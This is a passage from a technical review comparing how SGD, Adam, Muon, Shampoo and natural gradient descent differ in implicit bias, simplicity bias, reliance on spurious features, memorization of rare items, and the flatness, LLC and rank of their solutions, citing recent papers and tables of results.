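The two measures can also favor different functions. Suppose a model outputs $\sum_i (u_i^2 - v_i^2)x_i$, where $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$ is the weight on feature $i$, and the only training input is $(1,1,1,1)$, with target 4. Both $w=(4,0,0,0)$ and $w=(1,1,1,1)$ fit it. With all the $v_i$ at zero, both have a trace of 16, so label noise does not push SGD from one toward the other. Adam's measure is 4 for the first and 8 for the second, so Adam favors the first. On the new input $(1,0,0,0)$, the first outputs 4 and the second outputs 1.

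More generally, if the inputs are all $1$ or $-1$, minimizing the trace in this model means minimizing $\sum_i|w_i|$, while minimizing Adam's measure means minimizing $\sum_i\sqrt{|w_i|}$, which favors sparse solutions more strongly. Li and colleagues tested this on a regression where only 50 of 10,000 features affected the target. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly to nearly zero at around 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as they added data. They also varied the power in Adam's denominator between SGD's value and Adam's. Even a small change from SGD's value produced the abrupt drop, which is good evidence that the denominator causes the difference.

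Adam's preference can also make test error worse. In a second experiment, the target was a low-rank matrix and the model was a product of two or five matrices. Adam ended with a lower value of its own measure than SGD, but a higher trace and a higher test error. For this model, reducing the trace is roughly equivalent to reducing the sum of the singular values of the product, which favors low rank. Adam's measure depends on individual weights and has no such connection.

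The theorem applies only when the learning rate is small, the run is already close to a smooth set of minima, and there is no weight decay, so it doesn't cover AdamW. It also requires $1-\beta_2$ to shrink in proportion to $\eta^2$. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a learning rate of 0.001 means averaging squared gradients over about a million steps, whereas the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$ averages over about a thousand. Li and colleagues' framework includes Shampoo, but they don't give an explicit formula for what Shampoo reduces, and they don't list Muon.

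### Adam near highly degenerate minima

Adam also behaves differently from gradient descent at a single degenerate minimum. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, analyzed the loss $x^k/k$ for even $k$ of at least 4. Gradient descent slows down badly there, with $x$ shrinking only as $t^{-1/(k-2)}$. For $k=4$, each further factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many steps as it took to get that far. Adam with $\epsilon=0$ and suitable settings instead multiplies $x$ by a constant at each step:

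$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{x_t} \to \beta_2^{1/(2(k-2))}$$

The gradient shrinks so fast that new squared gradients add little to the running average $v_t$, which decays by a factor of $\beta_2$ per step. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the effective learning rate grow exponentially, and this offsets the vanishing curvature. With $k=4$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, the distance to the minimum falls by a factor of ten about every 920 steps.

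On the ordinary quadratic loss $x^2/2$, the same growth makes Adam unstable, and Bai and colleagues observed spikes in the loss. Their analysis covers the speed and stability of training one weight near one minimum, so it doesn't show that Adam prefers degenerate minima to ordinary ones. In a network, Adam might travel further along degenerate directions than SGD does in the same number of steps, which could affect where a run of fixed length stops. A positive $\epsilon$ eventually ends the effect.

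### Short runs, decaying learning rates and imperfect fits

Gradient descent approaches the largest $\ell_2$ margin at a rate of only $1/\log t$, although the loss falls as $1/t$. After 350,000 updates, roughly the minimum for DeepSeek-V4's largest model, $1/\log t$ is still about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues prove a faster rate for Adam, close to $t^{-1/3}$ with the best schedule. If the learning rate falls as $1/t$, their bound for Adam is also $1/\log t$. The direction of the weights at the end of a real run may therefore depend as much on the starting point and the schedule as on the limit in the theorem.

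Drift is also slow, taking on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that is 100 million steps, and 350,000 updates are 0.35% of that, though constant factors could make drift faster or slower. Drift per step scales with $\eta^2$, so lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak cuts drift per step to a hundredth. A run that decays its learning rate toward zero will therefore do most of its drifting early, when it may not yet be near a minimum.

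In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) studied finite runs by training a single classification layer on a stream of fresh examples labeled by a fixed teacher. They split the loss into two parts, one due to the length of the weights and the other to their direction. At a fixed learning rate, the part due to direction fell as $t^{-0.33}$ under SGD and as $t^{-0.08}$ under Adam, so halving it takes about 8 times as many steps with SGD and nearly 6,000 times as many with Adam. But when they tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the total loss fell at the same rate for all seven optimizers they tried, including Muon, as the amount of data grew. Learning-rate schedules changed the size of the loss but not that rate.

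Language models also never fit their data perfectly, because the same text can continue in several ways. Suppose the point $(2,1)$ appears four times, three times with label $+1$ and once with $-1$. The loss is then lowest wherever $2w_1+w_2=\ln 3\approx1.1$. Starting from zero, gradient descent stops at about $(0.44, 0.22)$ and sign descent, with small steps, at about $(0.37, 0.37)$. These two solutions still classify $(1,-1.5)$ differently, although no margin is involved. Adding that point to the training data four times, three times with label $-1$ and once with $+1$, gives the loss a single minimum at about $(0.14, 0.82)$, and any optimizer that converges must end there. In a linear model, the optimizer affects only what the data leave undetermined. A deep network can have many separate minima even when the data are rich, so the optimizer's effect there has to be studied experimentally.

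## Whether SGD, Adam and Muon learn simple features first

Networks trained by gradient descent often learn simple features first and harder ones later or never, a tendency called simplicity bias. A feature is a property of the input that helps predict the output. Some researchers call a feature simple if it carries a strong statistical signal, others if a linear boundary is enough to use it. Both definitions differ from a low LLC or a short description. In small experiments, SGD usually shows more simplicity bias than Adam or Muon, and whether that helps or hurts depends on the data.

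### Learning times in a linear network

The clearest account comes from a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the task splits into separate components. Each component's strength $s$ is a singular value of the average of $yx^\top$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the target. To learn a component, the network has to increase a product of two factors, $\sigma = ab$, until it reaches $s$.

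Suppose both factors start out small and equal. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

Under gradient descent, the gradient of each factor contains the other factor, so a component near zero hardly moves at first. It then grows exponentially at a rate of $2s$, which makes the learning time roughly proportional to $1/s$. Spectral descent, a simplified version of Muon, sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to 1, so both factors of every component still being learned grow at the same constant speed. Each component then follows $\sigma = t^2$ until it is fully learned at time $\sqrt{s}$.

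| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, time to reach 99% from $\sigma=0.001$ | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Spectral descent, time to finish | 2 | 1 |

The two rows use different units of time, so times can be compared only within a row. When gradient flow has learned 99% of the strong component, it has learned about 2% of the weak one. Spectral descent finishes the weak component first, when it has learned a quarter of the strong one. Dragutinović and colleagues prove both results. They credit the second to Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, which also shows that extra layers bring spectral descent's finishing times closer together.

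Both methods end at the same solution in this model. The order of learning affects the finished network only if training stops early, or if learning one feature removes the error that would drive learning another. The earlier training example, with input $(2,1)$ and target 5, shows the second case when the model is $a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$ and both products start at 0.001. Under gradient flow, the first product grows faster because its input is larger, and the error reaches zero before the second has grown much. Training ends with weights of about 2.48 and 0.05. Sign descent moves all four factors at the same speed and ends with both weights at 1.67. On the new input $(0,1)$, the two models output 0.05 and 1.67.

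Dragutinović and colleagues note that sign descent and spectral descent behave identically in linear networks with diagonal weight matrices. This suggests that Adam loses the same bias, but the general case is hard to analyze because Adam updates each weight separately.

### Why gradient descent can settle for a straight boundary

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues analyze a nonlinear case with one cluster of negative examples on the left and two clusters of positive examples on the right, one above the other. In one run the centers were at $(-0.375, 0)$ and $(0.225, \pm0.3)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but a boundary bent around the left cluster does better. The network has no bias terms, so its boundary must pass through the origin. The vertical line $x_1=0$ is 0.225 from the positive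 centers, while the bent line $2x_1+|x_2|=0$ is 0.335 from all three centers.

The network has one layer of ReLU units with fixed output weights of $1$ or $-1$. A unit with weight vector $w$ is active on inputs where $w\cdot x$ is positive, and only those inputs contribute to its gradient. A unit with output weight $1$ that points up and to the right is active on nearly all of the upper cluster and some of the lower one, and the vertical pulls of the two clusters partly cancel. With this run's numbers, the paper's gradient formula gives a push 36 degrees above the horizontal for a unit tilted at 45 degrees, and 6 degrees for a unit tilted at 20 degrees.

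Gradient descent therefore keeps turning the unit toward the horizontal, and the cancellation becomes more complete as the unit turns. Every unit ends up on the horizontal axis, so the network ignores the second coordinate and draws a straight vertical boundary. Sign descent takes equal steps in both coordinates, however weak the vertical push is. Units with output weight $1$ settle at 45 degrees, some pointing up and some down. The vertical push on the other units reverses on alternate steps, so they end up pointing left. Together, the two groups of units give the bent boundary $3x_1+|x_2|=0$.

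The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the score, but Vasudeva and colleagues found the same difference with 5,000 examples, a standard classification loss and Adam with momentum. Adam's boundary bent less with batches of 50, which fits Baek and colleagues' finding that small batches can bring Adam closer to gradient descent. The gain in accuracy was only 0.55 percentage points in the run above and 0.32 with 5,000 examples. The margin theorems don't predict any of this, because in a separable version of the task the straight and the bent boundary are both stationary points of the margin problem under either norm.

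### Adam and SGD on data with spurious features

A small difference on ordinary test data can become large when the data change. A spurious feature predicts the label only in the training data, while a core feature predicts it everywhere. If the spurious feature is also the simple one, a network that learns only simple features will fail when that feature no longer predicts the label.

Vasudeva and colleagues tested this by adding a colored patch to images of handwritten digits. Zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos had a green patch. They trained a two-layer network to the same loss with each optimizer and then swapped the colors. After the swap, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network matched a linear model's predictions on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

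Their most careful comparison uses strings of 50 bits. The label depends on eight core bits in a complicated way, and a single spurious bit matches it 90% of the time. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and compared networks at the lowest training loss that both had reached. Test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD. To find out what the hidden layers had learned, they retrained only the last layer to predict the core function. The resulting correlation with that function was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD. Both optimizers learned the simple feature, the spurious bit, first, but Adam soon came to rely on it much less while SGD kept using it. With another common initialization, the gap in test accuracy shrank from 8.3 points to 1.7.

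In the Dominoes dataset, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a photograph of a car or truck below. The photograph always determines the label, and the digit matches it 95% of the time in training. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst. For an 18-layer image network, Vasudeva and colleagues found:

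| Worst-group accuracy on Dominoes | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit half replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Switching to Adam reduced the network's reliance on the spurious feature but did not come close to removing it. The last row shows that the Adam network's hidden layers contained more usable information about the photographs, but the network hardly used it, scoring 14.2% when guessing would score about 50%. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, networks trained with either optimizer scored almost zero on the original images.

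Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on the other four datasets, which are standard benchmarks. The models predict whether a bird is a land or water species in Waterbirds, whether a person is blond in CelebA, how one sentence relates to another in MultiNLI, and whether a comment is toxic in CivilComments. The averages below weight each group equally, and the ± figures show the spread over four runs.

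| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 71.95 ± 0.94 | 73.44 ± 2.57 | 85.74 | 86.33 |
| CelebA | Gender | 67.64 ± 3.09 | 68.19 ± 2.66 | 93.73 | 94.10 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 54.38 ± 1.59 | 67.21 ± 1.93 | 80.17 | 81.78 |
| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.72 ± 4.22 | 69.64 ± 2.18 | 72.99 | 83.71 |

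The differences on the two image datasets are within the spread. On CivilComments, Adam also has a much higher average, so the SGD model may have learned the task less well. MultiNLI is the best evidence of the four because the averages are close and the worst groups differ by almost 13 points. But the researchers tried two learning rates for Adam and only one for SGD, so tuning could account for part of the gap.

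Muon gives similar results to Adam on such data. In their paper on imbalanced data, Vasudeva and colleagues searched widely over settings for every optimizer. Muon beat SGD on the worst groups of MultiNLI and CelebA, but Adam beat Muon on MultiNLI and roughly matched it on CelebA. On Dominoes, Muon was ahead of Adam early in training, but Adam caught up.

### When the spurious feature is the weaker one

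Dragutinović and colleagues dispute the general conclusion that losing simplicity bias protects a network against spurious features. They took images of handwritten digits and lit one extra pixel in each, at a position that depended on the digit. In training, the digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network separately with SGD and with the full version of Muon, using the best learning rate they found for each. They tested the trained networks on images where the pixel's position matched a different digit from the one shown.

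The SGD network mostly followed the shape, and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The SGD network still mostly followed the shape when trained for 100 epochs instead of 10. Small classifiers trained on the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network, so the networks differed in how much each feature affected the output.

SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images containing only the digit when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when it was bright. The linear theory predicts this kind of reversal, because the pixel's contribution to the average of $yx^\top$ is proportional to its brightness. If the pixel is dim, SGD learns the shape first and has little error left to correct by the time it would learn the pixel. If the pixel is bright, SGD learns it first. Muon learns both together in either case. The same pattern appeared when only 90% or 95%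 of the training images had the pixel, and Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was dim.

Dragutinović and colleagues have no independent measure of a feature's strength in a nonlinear network. They infer that the shape is stronger partly from SGD's preference for it, and that inference would be circular on its own. The brightness experiment is better evidence because it changes the strength of one feature in a known direction. The comparison also uses peak accuracy on digit-only images, and a developer without those test images wouldn't know when to stop training.

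The two groups' results are compatible. In the datasets where Adam and Muon helped, the spurious feature was probably the stronger one. Vasudeva and colleagues checked this for a version of the digit images in which color predicts the label 99% of the time, and found that the dominant components of the data corresponded to color and the weaker ones to shape. A dim pixel, by contrast, is a weaker signal than shape. Its rule ("look at which position is lit") is about as short as a rule can be, yet SGD relied more on the shape of the digit. SGD therefore favored the stronger signal over the feature with the shorter description.

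So neither optimizer is safer against spurious features in general. To choose between them on this basis, a developer would need to know which features are spurious and how strong they are, and with that knowledge could often correct the data directly. Vasudeva and colleagues found that giving rare groups more weight in the loss made learning more balanced than using Muon did, although reweighting requires group labels and Muon does not.

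### Shared structure and memorization

Learning features one at a time can also lead a network to a rule that covers many cases. This explains why, in the routing task described earlier, SGD found a shared solution while simplified Muon memorized the 14 training pairings. A direction in the shared layer that serves all 14 pairings receives gradient from all of them, while a direction that serves one pairing receives gradient only from that one. Under SGD, the shared direction therefore grows much faster and fits the data before the separate ones have developed. Simplified Muon makes all these directions grow at the same rate, so the shared direction no longer develops first.

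Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same effect in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The model had two attention layers with two heads each (a head is a unit that gathers information from other positions in the sequence). It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Steps of 3, for example, give 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on counting backward by 2. The model trained with SGD did almost as well on the new step as on steps of 2, but those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did poorly. The SGD model relied more on one head than the other, while the Muon model used both about equally.

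That difference matches their theory for a simplified form of attention, in which gradient flow activates heads one at a time and spectral descent activates them all together. But Muon still failed when the model had a single head, so learning the heads together can't be the whole explanation. Introducing the steps gradually during training didn't help Muon either. Switching on the weights gradually helped AdamW, although the result depended heavily on the learning rate.

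SGD's advantage also depended on the setup. It persisted with three or four heads and when the missing step was −1. It disappeared with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error, with layer normalization, or with feed-forward layers, because SGD then failed on the new step as well. Language models normally use all three, so this experiment is weak evidence about them. But it shows that an optimizer can affect whether a transformer finds a general rule, at least in this one setup.

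### Rare items

Learning components at equal rates hurts Muon on shared structure but helps it learn things that appear rarely. In an imbalanced dataset, a rare class or fact produces a weak component, which gradient descent learns late. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, in a linear model trained on sufficiently imbalanced data, spectral descent's advantage on the rarest class grows steadily until spectral descent has fitted that class. Gradient descent eventually catches up, so the advantage depends on stopping early. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, small transformers learned both rare and frequent words faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam.

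In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall by training a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon, Adam and SGD all learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly. SGD did badly on those who appeared rarely, Adam did better, and Muon was clearly the best.

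The theory treats a weight matrix as a store of facts, each with its own direction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 facts make up 80% of the data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. One large gradient step from zero gives each fact a score proportional to its frequency. By a rough calculation, when the model assigns 99% probability to the right answer for a common fact, it assigns about 0.2% for a rare one. A spectral step gives all the facts nearly equal scores, so the rare ones also reach about 99%. Sign descent can behave like either method, depending on how the model encodes the facts.

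The effect depends on which weights Muon updates. After 10,000 steps of ordinary language-model training, validation loss was 3.92 with Adam alone and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Using Muon only on the feed-forward matrices and the attention matrices that carry content between positions gave 3.59. Using it only on the attention matrices that determine how much each position attends to the others gave 3.89. Developers who split a model between Muon and AdamW may therefore get most of this effect or almost none of it, depending on the split.

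Learning a rare fact is much like memorizing a pairing in the routing task, because the model stores each item separately. That is necessary for an invented person's birthday, which can't be inferred from anyone else's, but it is a mistake for the routing pairings, which follow from a common rule. Real text contains both kinds of information, and Muon could help a model learn one while making the same model worse at learning the other.

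### Tests on language models in 2026

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, looked for this trade-off in GPT-2, a small language model. They pretrained one copy with AdamW and one with Muon. The Muon copy had a lower loss on ordinary text (2.974 against 3.010) and, before any fine-tuning, a much lower loss on mathematics problems (3.200 against 3.510). They then fine-tuned each copy with the same optimizer that had pretrained it. After fine-tuning, Muon's advantage varied by task, and the Muon copy did worse than the AdamW copy on mathematics. From another experiment, with synthetic text, they suggest that Muon tends toward rote memorization, which is a disadvantage when the model has to learn a pattern from the small amount of data typical of fine-tuning.

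Their measurements of the pretrained weights fit the linear theory. The stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, roughly counts the directions that carry substantial weight. It averaged 115 in the Muon model and 66 in the AdamW model. This doesn't show that the extra directions held memorized examples. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on Llama-2-7B, but that model had been pretrained with AdamW, so they couldn't test the effects of pretraining with Muon at that size. Muon's weakness on reasoning may also depend on the model or the fine-tuning method, since Muon matched AdamW in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

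Ruan, Zhang and colleagues reach a conclusion more favorable to Muon in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026). They trained two image classifiers and two language models (124 and 354 million weights) and tested them on corrupted images and text. The models trained with Muon handled the corruption better than those trained with Adam, adapted better to new tasks, and spread information over more directions in their internal representations. Ruan and colleagues regard that spread as useful diversity, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues saw a similar spread in the routing network as a sign of memorization.

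The tests differ enough that both readings could be right. Corrupting an image or a text weakens many features at once, so a model that relies on several can still use those that remain informative. The routing and counting tasks require one rule that extends to unseen combinations, and extra features don't provide it. Ruan and colleagues also gave each optimizer the same training budget, which doesn't guarantee the same training loss. They prove that Muon has larger margins than Adam even at equal loss in a simplified one-layer model, but in the full-sized models a better fit to the training data could explain some of Muon's advantage.

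## Flatness, degeneracy and generalization compared across optimizers

Several groups have trained the same network with different optimizers and measured the curvature, degeneracy or rank of the solutions. These measurements often differ by large factors. But which optimizer finds the simplest solution depends on the measure, the weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. The flatter of two solutions found by different optimizers also doesn't reliably generalize better.

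### Natural gradient descent against SGD

Saghir and colleagues directly compared the degeneracy of solutions found by SGD and NGD. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks with each optimizer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They expected NGD to find less degenerate solutions because it takes long steps where the predictions barely change, and such a step may carry it out of a nearly flat region. As expected, NGD solutions had a higher LLC across a range of network sizes. They also had a higher Hessian trace.

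They also varied the damping, which determines how strongly NGD differs from SGD. Their version inverts $F + \kappa I$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{d}\,\max(\mathrm{Tr}(F), \epsilon)$$

and $d$ is the number of weights. With a large smoothing constant $\alpha$, NGD behaves like SGD. As they lowered $\alpha$, the LLC of the NGD solutions rose. A graded effect like this is better evidence than a single comparison, but $\alpha$ also changes the size of the steps. In directions where $F$ is close to zero, the effective learning rate is $\eta/\kappa$. One of their networks has about 270,000 weights. If the trace of $F$ were 10, a learning rate of 0.01 would become about 27,000 in those directions with $\alpha = 0.01$, and about 2,700 with $\alpha = 0.1$.

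In another experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until its LLC had stabilized, then continued one copy with SGD and another with NGD. The LLC often rose under NGD, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. A higher NGD learning rate made it rise faster and level off higher. To check whether larger steps alone could explain the rise, they increased SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 after the split. SGD's LLC didn't increase, which rules out a uniform increase in step size as the explanation. But SGD's training and validation loss fell sharply at the higher rate, so that network can't have been close to a minimum at the split. Saghir and colleagues think NGD steers away from degenerate minima, but in such a run it may simply have been fitting the data further.

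The comparisons match the number of passes through the data but don't control for training loss. A solution with a higher LLC is not necessarily worse under the free-energy formula if it fits the data better. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, a loss lower by 0.002 offsets an LLC higher by 10. The statistics are also hard to interpret. The paper reports a "highest t-value of $1.9^{-31}$", but a clear difference produces a large t-value, so this is presumably a p-value of $1.9\times10^{-31}$. The main text doesn't say how many runs the test used. The direction of the effect is plausible for small networks, but its size at equal loss is unknown.

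### Seven optimizers on one arithmetic task

Shirodkar compared seven training setups on a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. All seven reached at least 98% validation accuracy, and the LLC of the whole network was nearly the same for each. The LLCs differed between setups when the sampler moved only the feed-forward weights or only the attention weights.

The table also gives the effective dimension, a measure that takes less compute to calculate. It is $\frac12\sum_i f_i/(f_i+\gamma)$, where the $f_i$ are approximate eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. Each direction adds about $1/2$ if its curvature is far above $\gamma$ and almost nothing if it is far below. The two "gauge" optimizers are Shirodkar's own variants, which ignore some symmetries of the attention layers. All figures are medians over three runs.

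| Optimizer | LLC, feed-forward | LLC, attention | Effective dimension, feed-forward | Effective dimension, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 756 | 624 | 65 | 191 |
| AdamW | 23 | 352 | 20 | 140 |
| AdamW, matched settings | 55 | 634 | 12 | 198 |
| Muon | 17 | 175 | 9 | 22 |
| Muon with weight decay | 27 | 146 | 6 | 14 |
| Gauge Muon | 66 | 207 | 49 | 122 |
| Gauge Adam | 0.4 | 230 | 0 | 258 |

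In the feed-forward layers, SGD's LLC is 33 times AdamW's, the opposite of what we'd expect if SGD favored degenerate solutions. Shirodkar attributes the gap to the lack of weight decay in the SGD runs. Weight decay shrinks unneeded hidden units. Once a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both near zero, small changes to them barely affect the output, so those directions become degenerate. Without weight decay, spare units keep their weights and still influence the predictions.

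Changing only AdamW's settings more than doubled its feed-forward LLC and brought its attention LLC level with SGD's, so the settings can matter as much as the update rule. The Muon results are less clear, because with weight decay the LLC is higher in the feed-forward layers but lower in attention. The plain Muon runs may also have had some weight decay, since Shirodkar groups them with the weight-decay runs elsewhere.

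A second experiment applied weight decay under every optimizer. A network with 64 hidden units learned to imitate one with 4, so most of its units were spare. With SGD, Adam and AdamW, spare units died completely. RMSProp, which resembles Adam without the averaged gradient, left no unit fully dead. When Shirodkar added noise to the targets, AdamW's spare units began to fit the noise and stayed alive, while SGD's still died and Adam's mostly did. So with weight decay, SGD produced at least as much of this kind of degeneracy as AdamW. Weight decay therefore probably explains much of the 33-fold gap, though none of the seven setups tested this directly by using SGD with weight decay on the addition task.

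Gauge Adam is the most extreme case. A scaling factor in front of the feed-forward layers collapsed to about $3\times10^{-9}$, so those layers received a constant input and no longer responded to the numbers. The network still solved the task using attention. Weight decay caused this collapse too, through the way Gauge Adam represents scale.

The sampler limits which optimizers can be compared this way. In a separate set of 18 checkpoints, it gave usable LLC estimates for only 11. It failed on the AdamW checkpoint, giving a negative estimate.

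### Shampoo and the rank of representations

Rank is another common measure of simplicity. To find the effective rank of a representation, we take the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, divide them by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and compute $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one eigenvalue has 97% of the total and three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

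Pascanu and colleagues expected Shampoo to produce representations of lower effective rank than SGD or Adam. A gradient estimates the effect of each weight separately, so if several weights could each correct the same error, gradient descent changes all of them, overshoots and has to reverse. Pascanu and colleagues think this wasted movement spreads the representation over unnecessary directions. Shampoo should avoid some of it because, unlike Adam, it accounts for how weights act together. A more compact representation would also leave more room for later tasks, which should reduce forgetting.

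In their experiment with three scrambled versions of MNIST, described earlier, Shampoo did have the lowest effective rank and forgot the least. They tuned each optimizer separately, ran ten random seeds and used test error to decide when to stop training on each version.

They also trained a two-layer network on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through each pair. With Adam, the final network was accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it also kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Shampoo still kept more accuracy on those pairs when Adam's learning rate was lowered. In the Adam network, the features for different digits pointed in more similar directions, which makes learning one digit more likely to disturb what the network learned about another.

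Both experiments show that a non-diagonal optimizer can change what a network retains. They don't show that low rank is the reason, because nobody changed the rank while keeping the optimizer fixed. The networks were also very small.

This result is surprising given the findings on Muon, which is almost Shampoo without averaging. Muon increased the number of directions in use in Dragutinović and colleagues' routing network, and Liu and colleagues found a higher stable rank in GPT-2's weights with Muon than with AdamW. Shampoo's averaging or the training on tasks in sequence could explain the difference. Pascanu and colleagues also measured representations, whereas Liu and colleagues measured weights.

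Two definitions of rank can give different values for the same matrix. Suppose representation A has one covariance eigenvalue of 10 and thirty of 1, and B has six of 1. Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, so A scores 4 and B scores 6. Effective rank reverses the order, giving 22.5 for A and 6 for B.

Comparing optimizers by weight rank can also give the opposite order from comparing them by LLC. In the attention layers of Shirodkar's transformers, the Muon family had higher weight rank but a lower LLC than the Adam family. This can happen because rank describes the weights, whereas the LLC describes how the loss responds to changes in them. For example, if a layer has a full-rank 100 by 100 weight matrix but the next layer uses only one of its outputs, we can change the weights behind the other 99 outputs without affecting the loss. Liu and colleagues also found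 that AdamW-trained models have much sparser activations than Muon-trained ones. AdamW's solutions therefore look simpler by weight rank or activation sparsity, while Muon's look simpler by LLC, at least in those attention layers.

### Sharpness under two learning-rate schedules

Changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse the ranking even when the measure stays the same. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with SGD, Adam and Muon, after extensively tuning each optimizer. They measured adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss when each weight may move in proportion to its size. Rescaling layers doesn't affect this measure. In the two-weight model, for example, raising both weights by 10% changes the output from 1 to 1.21 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$.

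| Adaptive sharpness | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 2.06 ± 0.91 | 1.93 ± 0.63 | 0.82 ± 0.23 |
| Linearly decaying learning rate | 0.32 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.10 |

Of the three optimizers, Muon finds the flattest solutions when the learning rate is constant but the sharpest when it decays, as is normal practice. Yet Muon had the best validation accuracy with the decaying schedule, 94% compared with 92% for the other two.

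Čović and colleagues also tested whether sharpness predicts the generalization gap, here the difference between training and validation accuracy. At a constant learning rate, the two were correlated within each optimizer. The correlations were between 0.45 and 0.69 over 64 runs per optimizer, so sharpness accounted for roughly 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. The relationship did not hold between optimizers, as Muon had much lower sharpness without a correspondingly smaller gap. With the decaying schedule, the correlation disappeared within optimizers as well.

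In their other experiment, Čović and colleagues examined the limit that a learning rate imposes on curvature, which is $2/\eta$ for plain gradient descent. For an optimizer that multiplies its averaged gradient by a matrix $P$, the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of $PH$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and is $(2+2\mu)/\eta$ with a momentum factor $\mu$. Earlier researchers had found that this eigenvalue stays near the limit for Adam and RMSProp. With Muon on a small fully connected network, it went well past the limit, but training didn't diverge. Čović and colleagues suspect that Muon's steps line up poorly with the sharpest directions, but they didn't test this. We can roughly infer the sharpness of a gradient descent solution from the learning rate, but we can't yet do this for Muon.

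### The early dispute over SGD and Adam

The idea that SGD finds better solutions than Adam goes back to *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), by Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues. They constructed a classification problem on which SGD makes no test errors and Adam does little better than guessing. They also found that Adam and similar optimizers often generalized worse than SGD on several practical tasks, even when they fitted the training data better.

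Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) replied in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that optimizer rankings depend on tuning. Adam behaves like SGD with momentum when $\epsilon$ is large, so with enough tuning it should never do worse. Adam did no worse in their experiments when they tuned $\epsilon$ along with the other settings. This undermines the claim that Adam generally generalizes worse. But the two update rules could still lead to different solutions, because tuning $\epsilon$ may have worked by making Adam act like SGD.

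Flatness is a fragile explanation for SGD's supposed advantage, though many researchers have relied on it. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) found that flatness correlated with test error among image classifiers trained with SGD, but that switching to Adam or another SGD variant could break the correlation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) examined larger models, mostly transformers, and found that adaptive sharpness generally correlated better with settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. In several cases, sharper models did better on data that differed from the training data.

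### Comparisons at equal loss

The strongest evidence for flatness comes from language models with the same pretraining loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum, then tested how useful the models' internal representations were for other tasks, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category.

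Even after the loss had levelled off, further training lowered the Hessian trace and raised accuracy on these tasks, by 1.6 points on one kind of text and 4.0 on another. A model trained with an extra objective, intended to make its representations less useful without raising its pretraining loss, had the same loss as the ordinary model (3.20) but a higher trace (19.3 versus 8.0) and lower accuracy (50.2% versus 55.7%). Larger models were also flatter and more accurate at nearly the same loss.

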